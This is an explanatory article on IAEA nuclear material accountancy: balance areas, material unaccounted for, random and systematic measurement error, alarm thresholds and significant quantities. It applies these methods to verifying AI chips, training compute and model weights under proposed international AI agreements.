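# Nuclear safeguards statistics applied to AI chips, training compute and model weights

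## What safeguards accountancy does and what an AI agreement would count

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Much of the work is bookkeeping. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium records what comes in and what goes out, and uses those records to calculate how much should still be there. Its staff also periodically stop and measure how much there is. When the material is a powder or a liquid, the two figures almost never agree, because no measurement is exact. Inspectors use statistics to judge whether the gap is ordinary measurement error or a sign that someone has taken material.

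Researchers who want international limits on artificial intelligence have proposed agreements that would need accounts of the specialised chips companies use to train AI models, the computation used in training, and possibly the finished models. Nuclear accountancy is an obvious source of methods. Its designers had plutonium and uranium in mind, so whether a method also works for AI depends a good deal on what kind of thing it has to count.

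### What the IAEA verifies

The legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire any, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no such duty but have signed voluntary agreements. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), each chooses which facilities to offer for inspection and may later withdraw them. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with a safeguards agreement of any type in force on 30 June 2025.

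*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements with states without nuclear weapons. A committee open to all IAEA members drafted it over 82 meetings. Each state runs a national system of accounts for its nuclear material and reports stocks and movements to the IAEA. Inspectors check those accounts with their own measurements and observations rather than keeping a second full set. They don't measure everything, because the template lists random sampling and other statistical techniques among the ways to keep costs down.

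Under paragraph 28 of the template, safeguards should provide "timely detection" if a state takes "significant quantities" of its peaceful nuclear material for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The risk of being caught early should also deter states from trying. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The goal for timely detection depends on the material. Carlson and colleagues list one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals are based on the time a state would need to convert the material to weapons-usable form, on the pessimistic assumption that it may already have hidden plants for doing so.

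The words "purposes unknown" mean that the IAEA need not prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb, which Carlson and colleagues think it could probably never do. If the agency has investigated, the state has no reasonable explanation and a weapons purpose is plausible, the matter can go to the agency's Board of Governors and from there to the UN Security Council. An AI agreement should probably include a similar clause, because inspectors who find 500 chips missing from a data centre will rarely be able to show what anyone computed on them.

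### Balance areas, items and bulk material

An operator compares its books with its stock for a material balance area over a balance period, the time between two successive physical stocktakings. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as an area, inside or outside a facility, where the quantity in every transfer in or out can be determined, and the stock inside can be determined when necessary. At the end of the period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock implied by the books and the stock measured by staff. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area gives this difference and its limits of accuracy.

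The boundary of a balance area is partly a matter of convenience. To protect commercially sensitive information in one step of a process, a state may ask for a special balance area around that step alone. Inspectors can then concentrate on what enters and leaves it. AI companies would have an interest in the same arrangement because they guard their training methods closely.

Accountancy takes two forms, depending on what is inside the boundary. Item accountancy covers separate, identifiable objects that stay intact while they are on the site, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor or storage pond. Inspectors count them, read their identification marks and check that nobody has opened them or swapped them for dummies. Bulk accountancy covers loose material, which the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse. One example is the plutonium solution in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve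 spent fuel to extract the useful material.

A discrepancy means different things in item and bulk accountancy. If the books of a storage pond list 1,000 assemblies and inspectors count 999, something has gone wrong, because MUF should be zero for items. It may be only a clerical mistake, but somebody has to find out. If the books of a reprocessing plant imply 100.0 kg of plutonium and the staff measure 99.6 kg, nobody can tell yet whether there is a problem. A gap is normal in bulk accountancy, and a long run of perfect zeros would be odd.

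In safeguards accountancy, an object counts as an item if it has a mark that inspectors can read and trust. The IAEA glossary classes uranium fuel pellets as bulk material, even though they are solid objects, when a plant holds a large number of them and does not identify each one for its accounts. Chips would also need such a mark to count as items.

### When a gap means something

To interpret the missing 0.4 kg, one has to know how much the measurements scatter, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. If someone weighs a bag holding exactly 1,000 g of flour a hundred times on a kitchen scale, the readings will cluster around 1,000 g, with small misses common and large ones rare. A plot of how often each reading occurs is usually close to the bell-shaped normal curve. The standard deviation describes the width of that curve. Strictly, it is the square root of the average squared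 distance from the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 g, about 68 of the hundred readings will fall between 998 and 1,002 g, and about 95 between 996 and 1,004 g.

A reading of 990 g would then be five standard deviations below the true weight. Chance alone would produce a reading that low less than once in a million weighings. It is much more likely that somebody has taken some flour or that the scale is faulty, but we cannot tell which from the reading.

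The plutonium problem is similar but involves more measurements. Many small errors, some positive and some negative, add together in MUF, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. A gap of 0.4 kg is unremarkable if measurement error alone would give MUF a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. If the standard deviation is 0.05 kg, the same gap is eight standard deviations, and the operator needs to explain it.

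### Correct declarations and complete ones

All of this tests whether the declared figures are correct, but not whether the state declared everything it should have, which safeguards specialists call completeness. Refining the balance cannot establish completeness, because no balance can be calculated for a plant that is missing from the books.

Carlson and colleagues describe how the IAEA recognised early on that a state might run a wholly separate nuclear programme, but designed its procedures around a cheat who would move material between declared and hidden facilities and so leave traces at the declared ones. The agency believed that inspectors had no means of detecting a separate programme, that states would not tolerate inspectors roaming their territory, and that governments would pass on what their intelligence services found. In 1991 Iraq, an NPT member with a safeguards agreement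 in force, turned out to be pursuing nuclear weapons. The agency began to develop stronger measures in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states give the agency more information and wider access. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025, 47 had still not brought such a protocol into force.

### Chips, training compute and model weights

AI chips are the most familiar of the three things an AI agreement might count. They are expensive physical objects that sit in racks where a person can look at them, so item accountancy looks like the natural method. The proposals tend to count them in H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work. Negotiators would still have to settle where the accounts begin and end. Full nuclear accounting starts once the material is pure enough for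 enrichment or fuel fabrication, rather than at the uranium mine, and stops when the material has been used up or is practicably irrecoverable. For chips, the starting point might be the factory gate or the data centre door, and somebody would have to witness the destruction of worn-out ones.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total cannot be measured directly afterwards, so it has to be calculated from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the share of their peak speed they reached. Reactor operators similarly calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel from records of the power generated. The closest nuclear parallel to cheating on training compute is an example in the IAEA glossary, in which an operator secretly puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor,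 irradiates it and removes it with plutonium in it. A company that ran a forbidden training job overnight on fully declared chips would be doing much the same, and a count of its chips the next morning would find none missing.

Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having to train it. A copy works as well as the original, so a thief can leave the owner's file in place, and a stocktaking that looks for missing items would not detect the theft.

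Some proposals set numerical limits on the first two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four set limits, while the other four focus on verification and leave the limits open. The strictest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents its figures as examples. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work towards AI smarter than humans. The other three proposals that set limits, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

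| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on chips or computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
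| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. A comparable disagreement in nuclear safeguards would be over whether a significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg or 8 tonnes. The choice of accounting method almost certainly depends on which threshold is adopted.

The last column limits a FLOP total, which builds up over time, while the other two limit the number of chips or the computing speed that somebody has at a given moment. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so licensing would begin at about 100 chips for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre. The limit for Scher and colleagues is 16 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take about five years to reach 10^24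 FLOP, so the cap on unmonitored chips does protect the ban at that scale. They would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 18 days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

None of these limits applies to weights. The closest is Scher and colleagues' separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Post-training requires the model's weights, so a government that has lost track of a set of weights has also lost track of who might be training the model further.

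### Agreements in late 2026

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 obliges states to account for chips, training compute or weights, and nothing Washington and Beijing have announced this autumn suggests that one is being negotiated. During a state visit in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The passages on AI in both governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), contain no limits, declarations or inspections. In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,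 2026), neither side has explained how that will work.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition that enforces their agreement, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Both countries are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so neither has had to open all its civilian nuclear material to the IAEA. The agreement would require them to accept a kind of inspection for chips that the treaty requires only of non-nuclear-weapon states.

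## The material balance and its measurement error

At the end of each balance period, the operator of a plant works out the material unaccounted for with one line of arithmetic:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The opening stock is what the staff measured at the previous stocktaking. Receipts are everything that has entered the balance area since then, and shipments are everything that has left it, including waste. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments is the book stock. The closing stock is what the staff measure at the new stocktaking. If a plant starts a month with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 600.0 kg, ships 598.0 kg and then measures 101.2 kg, the book stock is 102.0 kg and MUF is 0.8 kg.

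A positive MUF is an apparent loss of material, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. Each closing stock is also the next period's opening stock, so an error in it affects two balances in opposite directions. If the staff overlook a 2 kg can in March and find it in April, MUF will be 2 kg too high in March and 2 kg too low in April. Radioactive decay also removes material. Croft and Burr (2021), in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, include it among the transfers where it matters, as it does for plutonium-241, which loses about 5 per cent of its mass a year.

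### Why the balance rarely closes

Items can be counted exactly, so their MUF should be zero. Every measurement except counting has some error, according to Shoman's *MAPIT User's Guide* (2024), the manual for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

Sealed containers have the same advantage, even if nobody knows exactly what is in them. Suppose a can holds 10.00 kg but is recorded as 10.03 kg. As long as the can stays sealed, the same 10.03 kg goes into both the opening and the closing stock, so the 0.03 kg error cancels out of MUF. Only material that has moved or changed during the period, which Croft and Burr call the active inventory, adds new measurement error to the balance.

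To measure bulk material, staff weigh it or measure its volume, take a sample, and analyse the sample for its plutonium or uranium content. The IAEA (1982) set out these three steps in a statistical manual for its inspectors. Each step adds an error. The scale may be slightly off, the few grams sampled may be richer in plutonium than the rest of the can, and the laboratory's result will vary from one analysis to the next.

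Powder settles in glove boxes, ducts and filters, and solutions leave deposits in pipes. This trapped material, called holdup, is still in the plant, but the closing stock includes at best a rough estimate of it, so MUF goes up. When workers clean the equipment and recover the material, MUF goes down again. Waste can also raise MUF. If plutonium leaves the plant on gloves and rags without being measured, it is missing from the recorded shipments and looks like a loss.

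Bookkeeping mistakes also affect MUF. The IAEA's manual defines an error as the difference between the measured value and the true one, and a mistake as any difference between the reported value and the measured one. If a clerk types 10.30 kg instead of 10.03 kg, MUF shifts by 0.27 kg. The statistics of measurement error apply only to records free of mistakes, so someone has to find and correct any mistakes before anyone interprets MUF.

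Theft is therefore one of several explanations for a large positive MUF. Croft and Burr also list accidental loss, holdup, a change in the process and a measurement bias that nobody has allowed for. They point out that a small or even negative MUF does not rule out a loss, since measurement error may have hidden it.

### Random and systematic error

Sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give MUF, depends on the errors of the individual measurements. The usual model for a single measurement is

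measured value = true value × (1 + s + r)

where r is the random error and s the systematic error, both as fractions of the true value. Each measurement has its own r. The value of s is the same for every measurement made with the same instrument until somebody recalibrates it. If a scale reads 0.4 per cent high this month, it adds about 40 g to every 10 kg batch, and the random error scatters the readings around 10.04 kg.

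Nobody knows the value of s, because the staff would correct for a bias they knew about, but they can estimate how large it is likely to be. The model treats r and s as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and standard deviations δr and δs. If δs is 0.5 per cent, the instrument's bias has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within 0.5 per cent of zero.

These two kinds of error behave very differently when a plant adds up many batches. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is easier to work with here. It is the average squared error. For two batches of the same size with errors e1 and e2, the squared error of the total is

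(e1 + e2)² = e1² + e2² + 2 × e1 × e2

If the errors are random, the product e1 × e2 is positive as often as negative and averages out at zero. The variance of the total is then twice that of one batch. If the error is systematic, e1 and e2 are equal, the product is as large as either square, and the variance is four times that of one batch. With n batches there are n squares and n × (n − 1) products. Random variance therefore grows as n, and systematic variance as n + n × (n − 1), which is n². For n batches of m kilograms each:

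random variance = n × (m × δr)²

systematic variance = n² × (m × δs)²

MUF combines four terms of this kind. If the errors in different terms are unrelated, their variances add, even for the subtracted terms, because squaring removes the minus sign. Sigma-MUF is the square root of that sum.

### A plant that handles 600 kg a month

In this example, a plant receives 600 kg of plutonium a month in 60 batches of 10 kg and ships the same amount in the same way. The random error is 1 per cent per batch and the systematic error is 0.5 per cent. The plant measures receipts and shipments with different instruments, so their systematic errors are independent. For now, the example excludes the opening and closing stocks.

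One per cent of 10 kg is 0.1 kg, so the random variance of a month's receipts is 60 × 0.1², or 0.6 kg². The systematic error is the same 0.05 kg in every batch, so over 60 batches it adds up to 3 kg, with a variance of 9 kg². Receipts therefore contribute 9.6 kg² and shipments another 9.6 kg². The total variance is 19.2 kg², and its square root is about 4.4 kg.

| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
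| Batches each way | 60 | 720 |
| Plutonium each way | 600 kg | 7,200 kg |
| Random variance, both flows | 1.2 kg² | 14.4 kg² |
| Systematic variance, both flows | 18 kg² | 2,592 kg² |
| Sigma-MUF | 4.4 kg | 51 kg |

Systematic error accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in the month and more than 99 per cent in the year, although it is only half as large as the random error on any single batch. With these figures, the two contributions are equal after four batches. As a share of throughput, sigma-MUF falls only from 0.73 per cent for the month to 0.71 per cent for the year, but the significant quantity remains 8 kg of plutonium however much the plant handles.

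Repeating the measurements would barely reduce sigma-MUF. If the staff measured every batch four times and took the average, the random variance would fall to a quarter, but the monthly sigma-MUF would fall only from 4.4 to 4.3 kg. With a hundred measurements per batch it would still be 4.2 kg, because all the readings would have the same bias. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, derive a formula with the same structure for the differences between operators' and inspectors' figures, and conclude that extra measurements cannot reduce the systematic part. Estimates of training compute have the same weakness. If an inspector assumes the wrong utilisation for every hour of a training run, averaging over more hours will not remove the error.

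A smaller systematic error does help. Halving it to 0.25 per cent would bring the monthly sigma-MUF down to 2.4 kg.

Recalibration can also help over longer periods. The 51 kg in the table rests on the assumption that the same bias lasts all year. If the plant recalibrated every month and each calibration had an independent error, the twelve monthly variances would add up, and the yearly figure would be about 15 kg. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice because, as Croft and Burr note, a plant that uses the same reference items for every calibration carries part of the error over from one calibration to the next.

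Whether the errors in receipts and shipments are independent matters just as much. If both were measured on the same instrument with the same bias, the plant would overstate what came in and what went out by the same 3 kg or so. Those errors would cancel, and sigma-MUF would be only 1.1 kg. This arrangement is unusual, because material often enters a plant in one form and leaves in another, but it shows why Croft and Burr call it bad practice to assume that errors are unrelated without checking.

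The same cancellation is one reason the example leaves out the stocks. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* gives a fuller formula, with a term that subtracts the systematic error common to the opening and closing stocks. If the plant in the example held 200 kg in 20 cans at both stocktakings and measured them with one instrument between calibrations, the systematic errors would cancel completely. The random errors would raise the monthly sigma-MUF from 4.38 to 4.43 kg. A large holdup could change this. Sandia's formula also treats each flow as a single measurement per period, so it gives 9.5 kg for the example unless the user divides the random variance by the number of batches.

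### Where the error figures come from

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.5 per cent. Such figures come partly from calibration, in which staff measure a few reference items whose content they know well and work out how the instrument's reading relates to the amount of material. A neutron counter, for example, registers the neutrons that plutonium gives off, and the calibration converts the count into grams. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives three to ten as the usual number of reference items for instruments that measure material without opening or dissolving it.

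With so few items, random errors during calibration will make the conversion slightly wrong. Every later measurement with the instrument will then be wrong in the same way, so the error becomes systematic. Calibration also takes place under better conditions than most measurements. Bonner and colleagues describe inspectors taking detectors into plants where the surroundings vary and the material may be uneven or unlike the reference items.

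The IAEA therefore relies on a second source, its own records. When inspectors verify an item, they measure what the operator has already measured, and the agency has kept these pairs of results for more than 30 years. Although neither party knows the item's true content, a method that goes back to the statistician Frank Grubbs can use the pairs to separate the operator's error from the inspector's.

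Suppose the operator and the inspector measure the same set of cans, which hold different amounts. A fuller can raises both readings, while the two parties' errors are unrelated. The covariance of the readings, which measures how far they rise and fall together, therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting it from the variance of each party's readings leaves the variance of that party's random error. Say the covariance is 0.0400 kg², the variance of the operator's readings is 0.0404 kg² and that of the inspector's is 0.0500 kg². The operator's random error then has a variance of 0.0004 kg² and a standard deviation of 0.02 kg. The inspector's has a standard deviation of 0.10 kg. Analysts estimate the systematic errors from how far the average readings shift from one inspection to the next.

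The method is unreliable when there are few pairs of measurements. If chance had made the covariance 0.0410 kg² in this example, the method would have given the operator's error a negative variance, which is impossible. Burr and colleagues show a closely related problem in real data from three inspections, in each of which the operator and inspector both measured four drums of uranium oxide powder. In two of the inspections, the inspector's readings tended to fall as the operator's rose, so the estimated variance of the true contents was negative. Their simulations suggest that two inspections of two items each are probably too few to be useful, whereas three to five inspections of ten items each are informative and affordable. Bonner and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of the method that lets analysts rule out impossible values in advance and use what they already know about the relative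 size of the errors.

If the operator and inspector calibrate their instruments with the same faulty reference material, their results will also share the resulting bias, and comparing the paired data will not detect it.

### The International Target Values

The IAEA publishes benchmarks for the accuracy of safeguards measurements, called International Target Values. A European association of safeguards researchers drew up the first list in 1979, and the agency issued its own in 1993. The current edition is *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). The agency's analysts make initial estimates from the paired data, and outside experts then review them and agree on the final values. Where there are too few data, the experts supply provisional values based on technical judgement. Until recently the agency revised the list about once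 a decade, but Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024) report in *International Target Values* that it now reviews the values continuously, with a network of more than 100 experts.

The values are goals rather than legal requirements. They give the accuracy that a typical plant laboratory or inspection team should be able to reach on one sample or item under normal working conditions. Each entry has a random component, a systematic component and a total, which is the square root of the sum of the two components' squares.

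| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an item up to 20 kg, electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Volume in the main accounting tank, new large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Volume in the main accounting tank, older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| Plutonium content of a sample, mass spectrometry in a glove box | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| Plutonium oxide in a can, neutron counter | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
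| Clean scrap of mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, neutron counter | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Plutonium oxide in a waste drum, neutron counter | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

Pure material in a standard container is the easiest to measure, and scrap and waste are much harder. Some of the hardest cases have no figure. In the 2022 edition, the rows for gamma-ray measurements of uranium trapped in ventilation ducts and process equipment are still empty.

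The worked example uses the values for plutonium oxide in a can. Neutron counters suit inspectors because they measure a can quickly without opening it. According to Burr and colleagues, operators often analyze samples in a laboratory, and their figures are usually more accurate. The example may therefore overstate the error in a plant's own accounts.

Laboratory analysis would reduce the monthly sigma-MUF from 4.4 to 0.9 kg and the yearly figure from 51 to about 10 kg. The plutonium in a batch is its weight multiplied by the plutonium fraction in the sample, so the relative variances of the two measurements add. The target for the random error of sampling plutonium oxide is 0.1 per cent. Combining this with the errors of the balance and the best mass spectrometry gives a random error of about 0.18 per cent per batch and a systematic error of about 0.10 per cent. These results are probably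 a little optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the systematic error of sampling, for which the IAEA has not yet set a value. Even so, the standard deviation of a year's measurement error is larger than a significant quantity.

### The dispute over how to estimate uncertainty

When experts met to prepare the 2010 edition of the target values, they had what the IAEA calls a "passionate discussion" about whether the values were consistent with the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. This guide, usually called the GUM, is the international standard that most measurement laboratories follow. A laboratory that uses it works from the bottom up. It writes the result as a function of everything that goes into it, such as weights, counts and correction factors, and assigns an uncertainty to each input. It then calculates how these uncertainties combine. For a result y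 that depends on two inputs a and b, the rule is

variance of y = (∂y/∂a)² × variance of a + (∂y/∂b)² × variance of b + 2 × (∂y/∂a) × (∂y/∂b) × covariance of a and b

The symbol ∂y/∂a means how much y changes for a small change in a. Statisticians call this rule the propagation of variance, and it is also the rule behind sigma-MUF. Every such factor in the MUF formula is 1 or −1, so when the terms are unrelated, the variance of MUF is the sum of their variances. Both camps therefore used the same mathematics, but they disagreed about what its inputs and outputs should be.

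A laboratory following the GUM usually reports one total uncertainty for each result, and some of the experts at the meeting asked why the target values needed separate random and systematic components. The agency's evaluators replied that they have to add up many results and cannot do this correctly from a single total. In the worked example, the total uncertainty per batch is 1.1 per cent. An evaluator who had only this figure would get a monthly sigma-MUF of 1.2 kg by treating it as random, or 9.5 kg by treating it as systematic. The correct value, using both components, is 4.4 kg. The meeting agreed to keep the two components and add a column for the total.

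The GUM's rule would also give 4.4 kg if the laboratory reported the covariance between batches, but Bonner and colleagues point out that the guide does not estimate the two components separately. They also criticise its brief treatment of calibration, where much of the systematic error originates.

Wuester and Norman (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, did not expect the GUM-based and statistical error-model approaches to merge, because laboratories must report a measurement while safeguards evaluators must decide whether a discrepancy is significant. Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, brought members of both groups together to agree on common terms and methods. The IAEA reports that all parties accepted that the approaches are mathematically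 equivalent and suit different purposes.

Although this settles the argument about principle, Croft and Burr report that error estimates from paired data or other comparisons are typically larger than bottom-up ones. They call the gap "dark uncertainty" and attribute it to sources of error that the bottom-up analysis missed, sometimes because experts are overconfident in their own technique. Bonner and colleagues describe a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment whose random error can be below 0.5 per cent under good conditions, but measurements on drums of uranium oxide suggested a larger error than the analysts had expected.

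The larger estimates seem safer for deciding whether material is missing, because they come from measurements in working plants. However, they do not show where the error comes from, so an operator who wants to reduce it needs the bottom-up analysis. The IAEA is exploring methods that combine the two. If a modest amount of dark uncertainty made the example plant's systematic error 0.7 per cent instead of 0.5, the monthly sigma-MUF would be 6.0 kg, and an inspector who still expected 4.4 kg would too often mistake ordinary measurement error for a loss.

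## How large a loss can be detected

An inspector who has calculated MUF and its standard deviation, sigma-MUF, must decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. A lower threshold catches smaller losses, including thefts that would otherwise pass as measurement error, but it also causes more false alarms for honest operators. The smaller sigma-MUF is, the smaller the loss an inspector can detect without causing more false alarms.

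### Setting the threshold

If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ (sigma-MUF). If someone has taken an amount L, the curve is centred on L but has the same width, because the measurements are just as noisy. The inspector has only one value of MUF and cannot be sure which curve it came from. The usual rule is to raise an alarm if MUF is more than k standard deviations above zero.

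The false-alarm probability is the share of the curve around zero that lies above the threshold. The detection probability is the share of the curve around L that lies above it. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its mean, then

false-alarm probability = 1 − Φ(k)

detection probability = Φ(L/σ − k)

Only 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. For a detection probability of 95 per cent, L has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold, so that only 5 per cent of the curve around it falls short. The smallest loss that satisfies both conditions is

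L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

In the example plant, which handles 600 kg of plutonium a month, σ is 4.4 kg on a monthly balance. The alarm threshold is 7.2 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 14 kg. On a yearly balance, σ is 51 kg, the alarm threshold is 84 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is 168 kg.

Smaller losses can also set off the alarm, but less reliably. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is about 57 per cent on the monthly balance and 7 per cent on the yearly one. The yearly figure is barely above the 5 per cent chance of an alarm in a year when nobody has taken anything.

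Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. On the monthly balance, the options look like this:

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm probability | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg | 43% | 95% | 8.0 kg |
| 5.6 kg | 10% | 71% | 12.8 kg |
| 7.2 kg | 5% | 57% | 14.4 kg |
| 10.2 kg | 1% | 31% | 17.4 kg |
| 13.1 kg | 0.1% | 12% | 20.4 kg |

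The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability, and describes tests at two or three standard deviations. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a test on the example plant's monthly balance would miss an 8 kg loss more than two-thirds of the time. Detecting 95 per cent of such losses would mean accepting false alarms in 43 per cent of months without a loss. On the yearly balance, the same detection rate would produce false alarms in 93 per cent of years without a loss, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a loss.

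Even with a sensible threshold, most alarms can be false if thefts are rare. Suppose someone steals 14.4 kg in one month out of every hundred. Over 10,000 months there would be 100 thefts, and 95 of them would set off the alarm. The alarm would also go off in 495 of the 9,900 months without a theft. The chance that an alarm was real would therefore be 16 per cent, not 95 per cent, which is a good reason to treat an alarm as the start of an investigation.

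The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows σ. If dark uncertainty had raised σ from 4.4 to 6.0 kg without the inspector's knowledge, the 7.2 kg threshold would produce false alarms in about 12 per cent of months instead of 5.

The formula works for plutonium and for any other quantity whose measurement error is roughly normal and of known size. If inspectors could estimate a company's yearly training compute with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, a hidden training run would have to add about a third to the total before they could detect it by the same standard.

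### The amounts the IAEA aims to detect

The template for safeguards agreements calls for timely detection of significant quantities but defines neither term. The job of defining them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group worked on the problem for several years. In 1977 it proposed figures for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability.

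The quantities and times below resulted from SAGSI's work. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon parts, if it had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide or nitrate | 1 month |
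| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's "significant quantity" allows for material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining. It is different from a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that, contrary to common belief, it is also not the minimum needed for a bomb. A state that had diverted 7 kg of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity, might well have enough for one.

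The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher because a state would have to enrich the material further. How much protection this gives depends on how enriched the material already is. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment, the top of the low-enriched range, contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Further enrichment would turn it into nearly 80 kg of weapons-usable uranium, or about three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

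Cochran finds the conversion times plausible. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the goal for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium is a month, since a state could have its weapon parts before then. Even a month would leave too little time for the IAEA to report to its board, the board to report to the Security Council and diplomats to apply pressure. The IAEA may also set longer goals for a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity.

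SAGSI's guidelines recommended at least a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms below 5 per cent, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The 3.29σ rule uses the stricter end of that range, 95 per cent. At 90 per cent detection the multiple falls to 2.93, which makes little difference to a large plant.

The IAEA now sets performance targets for each state separately, and these can include a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. When inspectors decide how many items to check, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent.

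Inspectors therefore need to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over a whole balance period, even a little at a time, and to discover a sudden loss of that size within the timeliness goal. The example plant's yearly balance meets neither requirement, because 8 kg is far too small for it to detect and a theft in January could go unnoticed until the stocktaking in December.

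### Rokkasho

The standard test of these goals is the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, which has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) describe the plant as the largest and most complex safeguards task the IAEA had faced. Spent fuel of this kind is about 1 per cent plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities.

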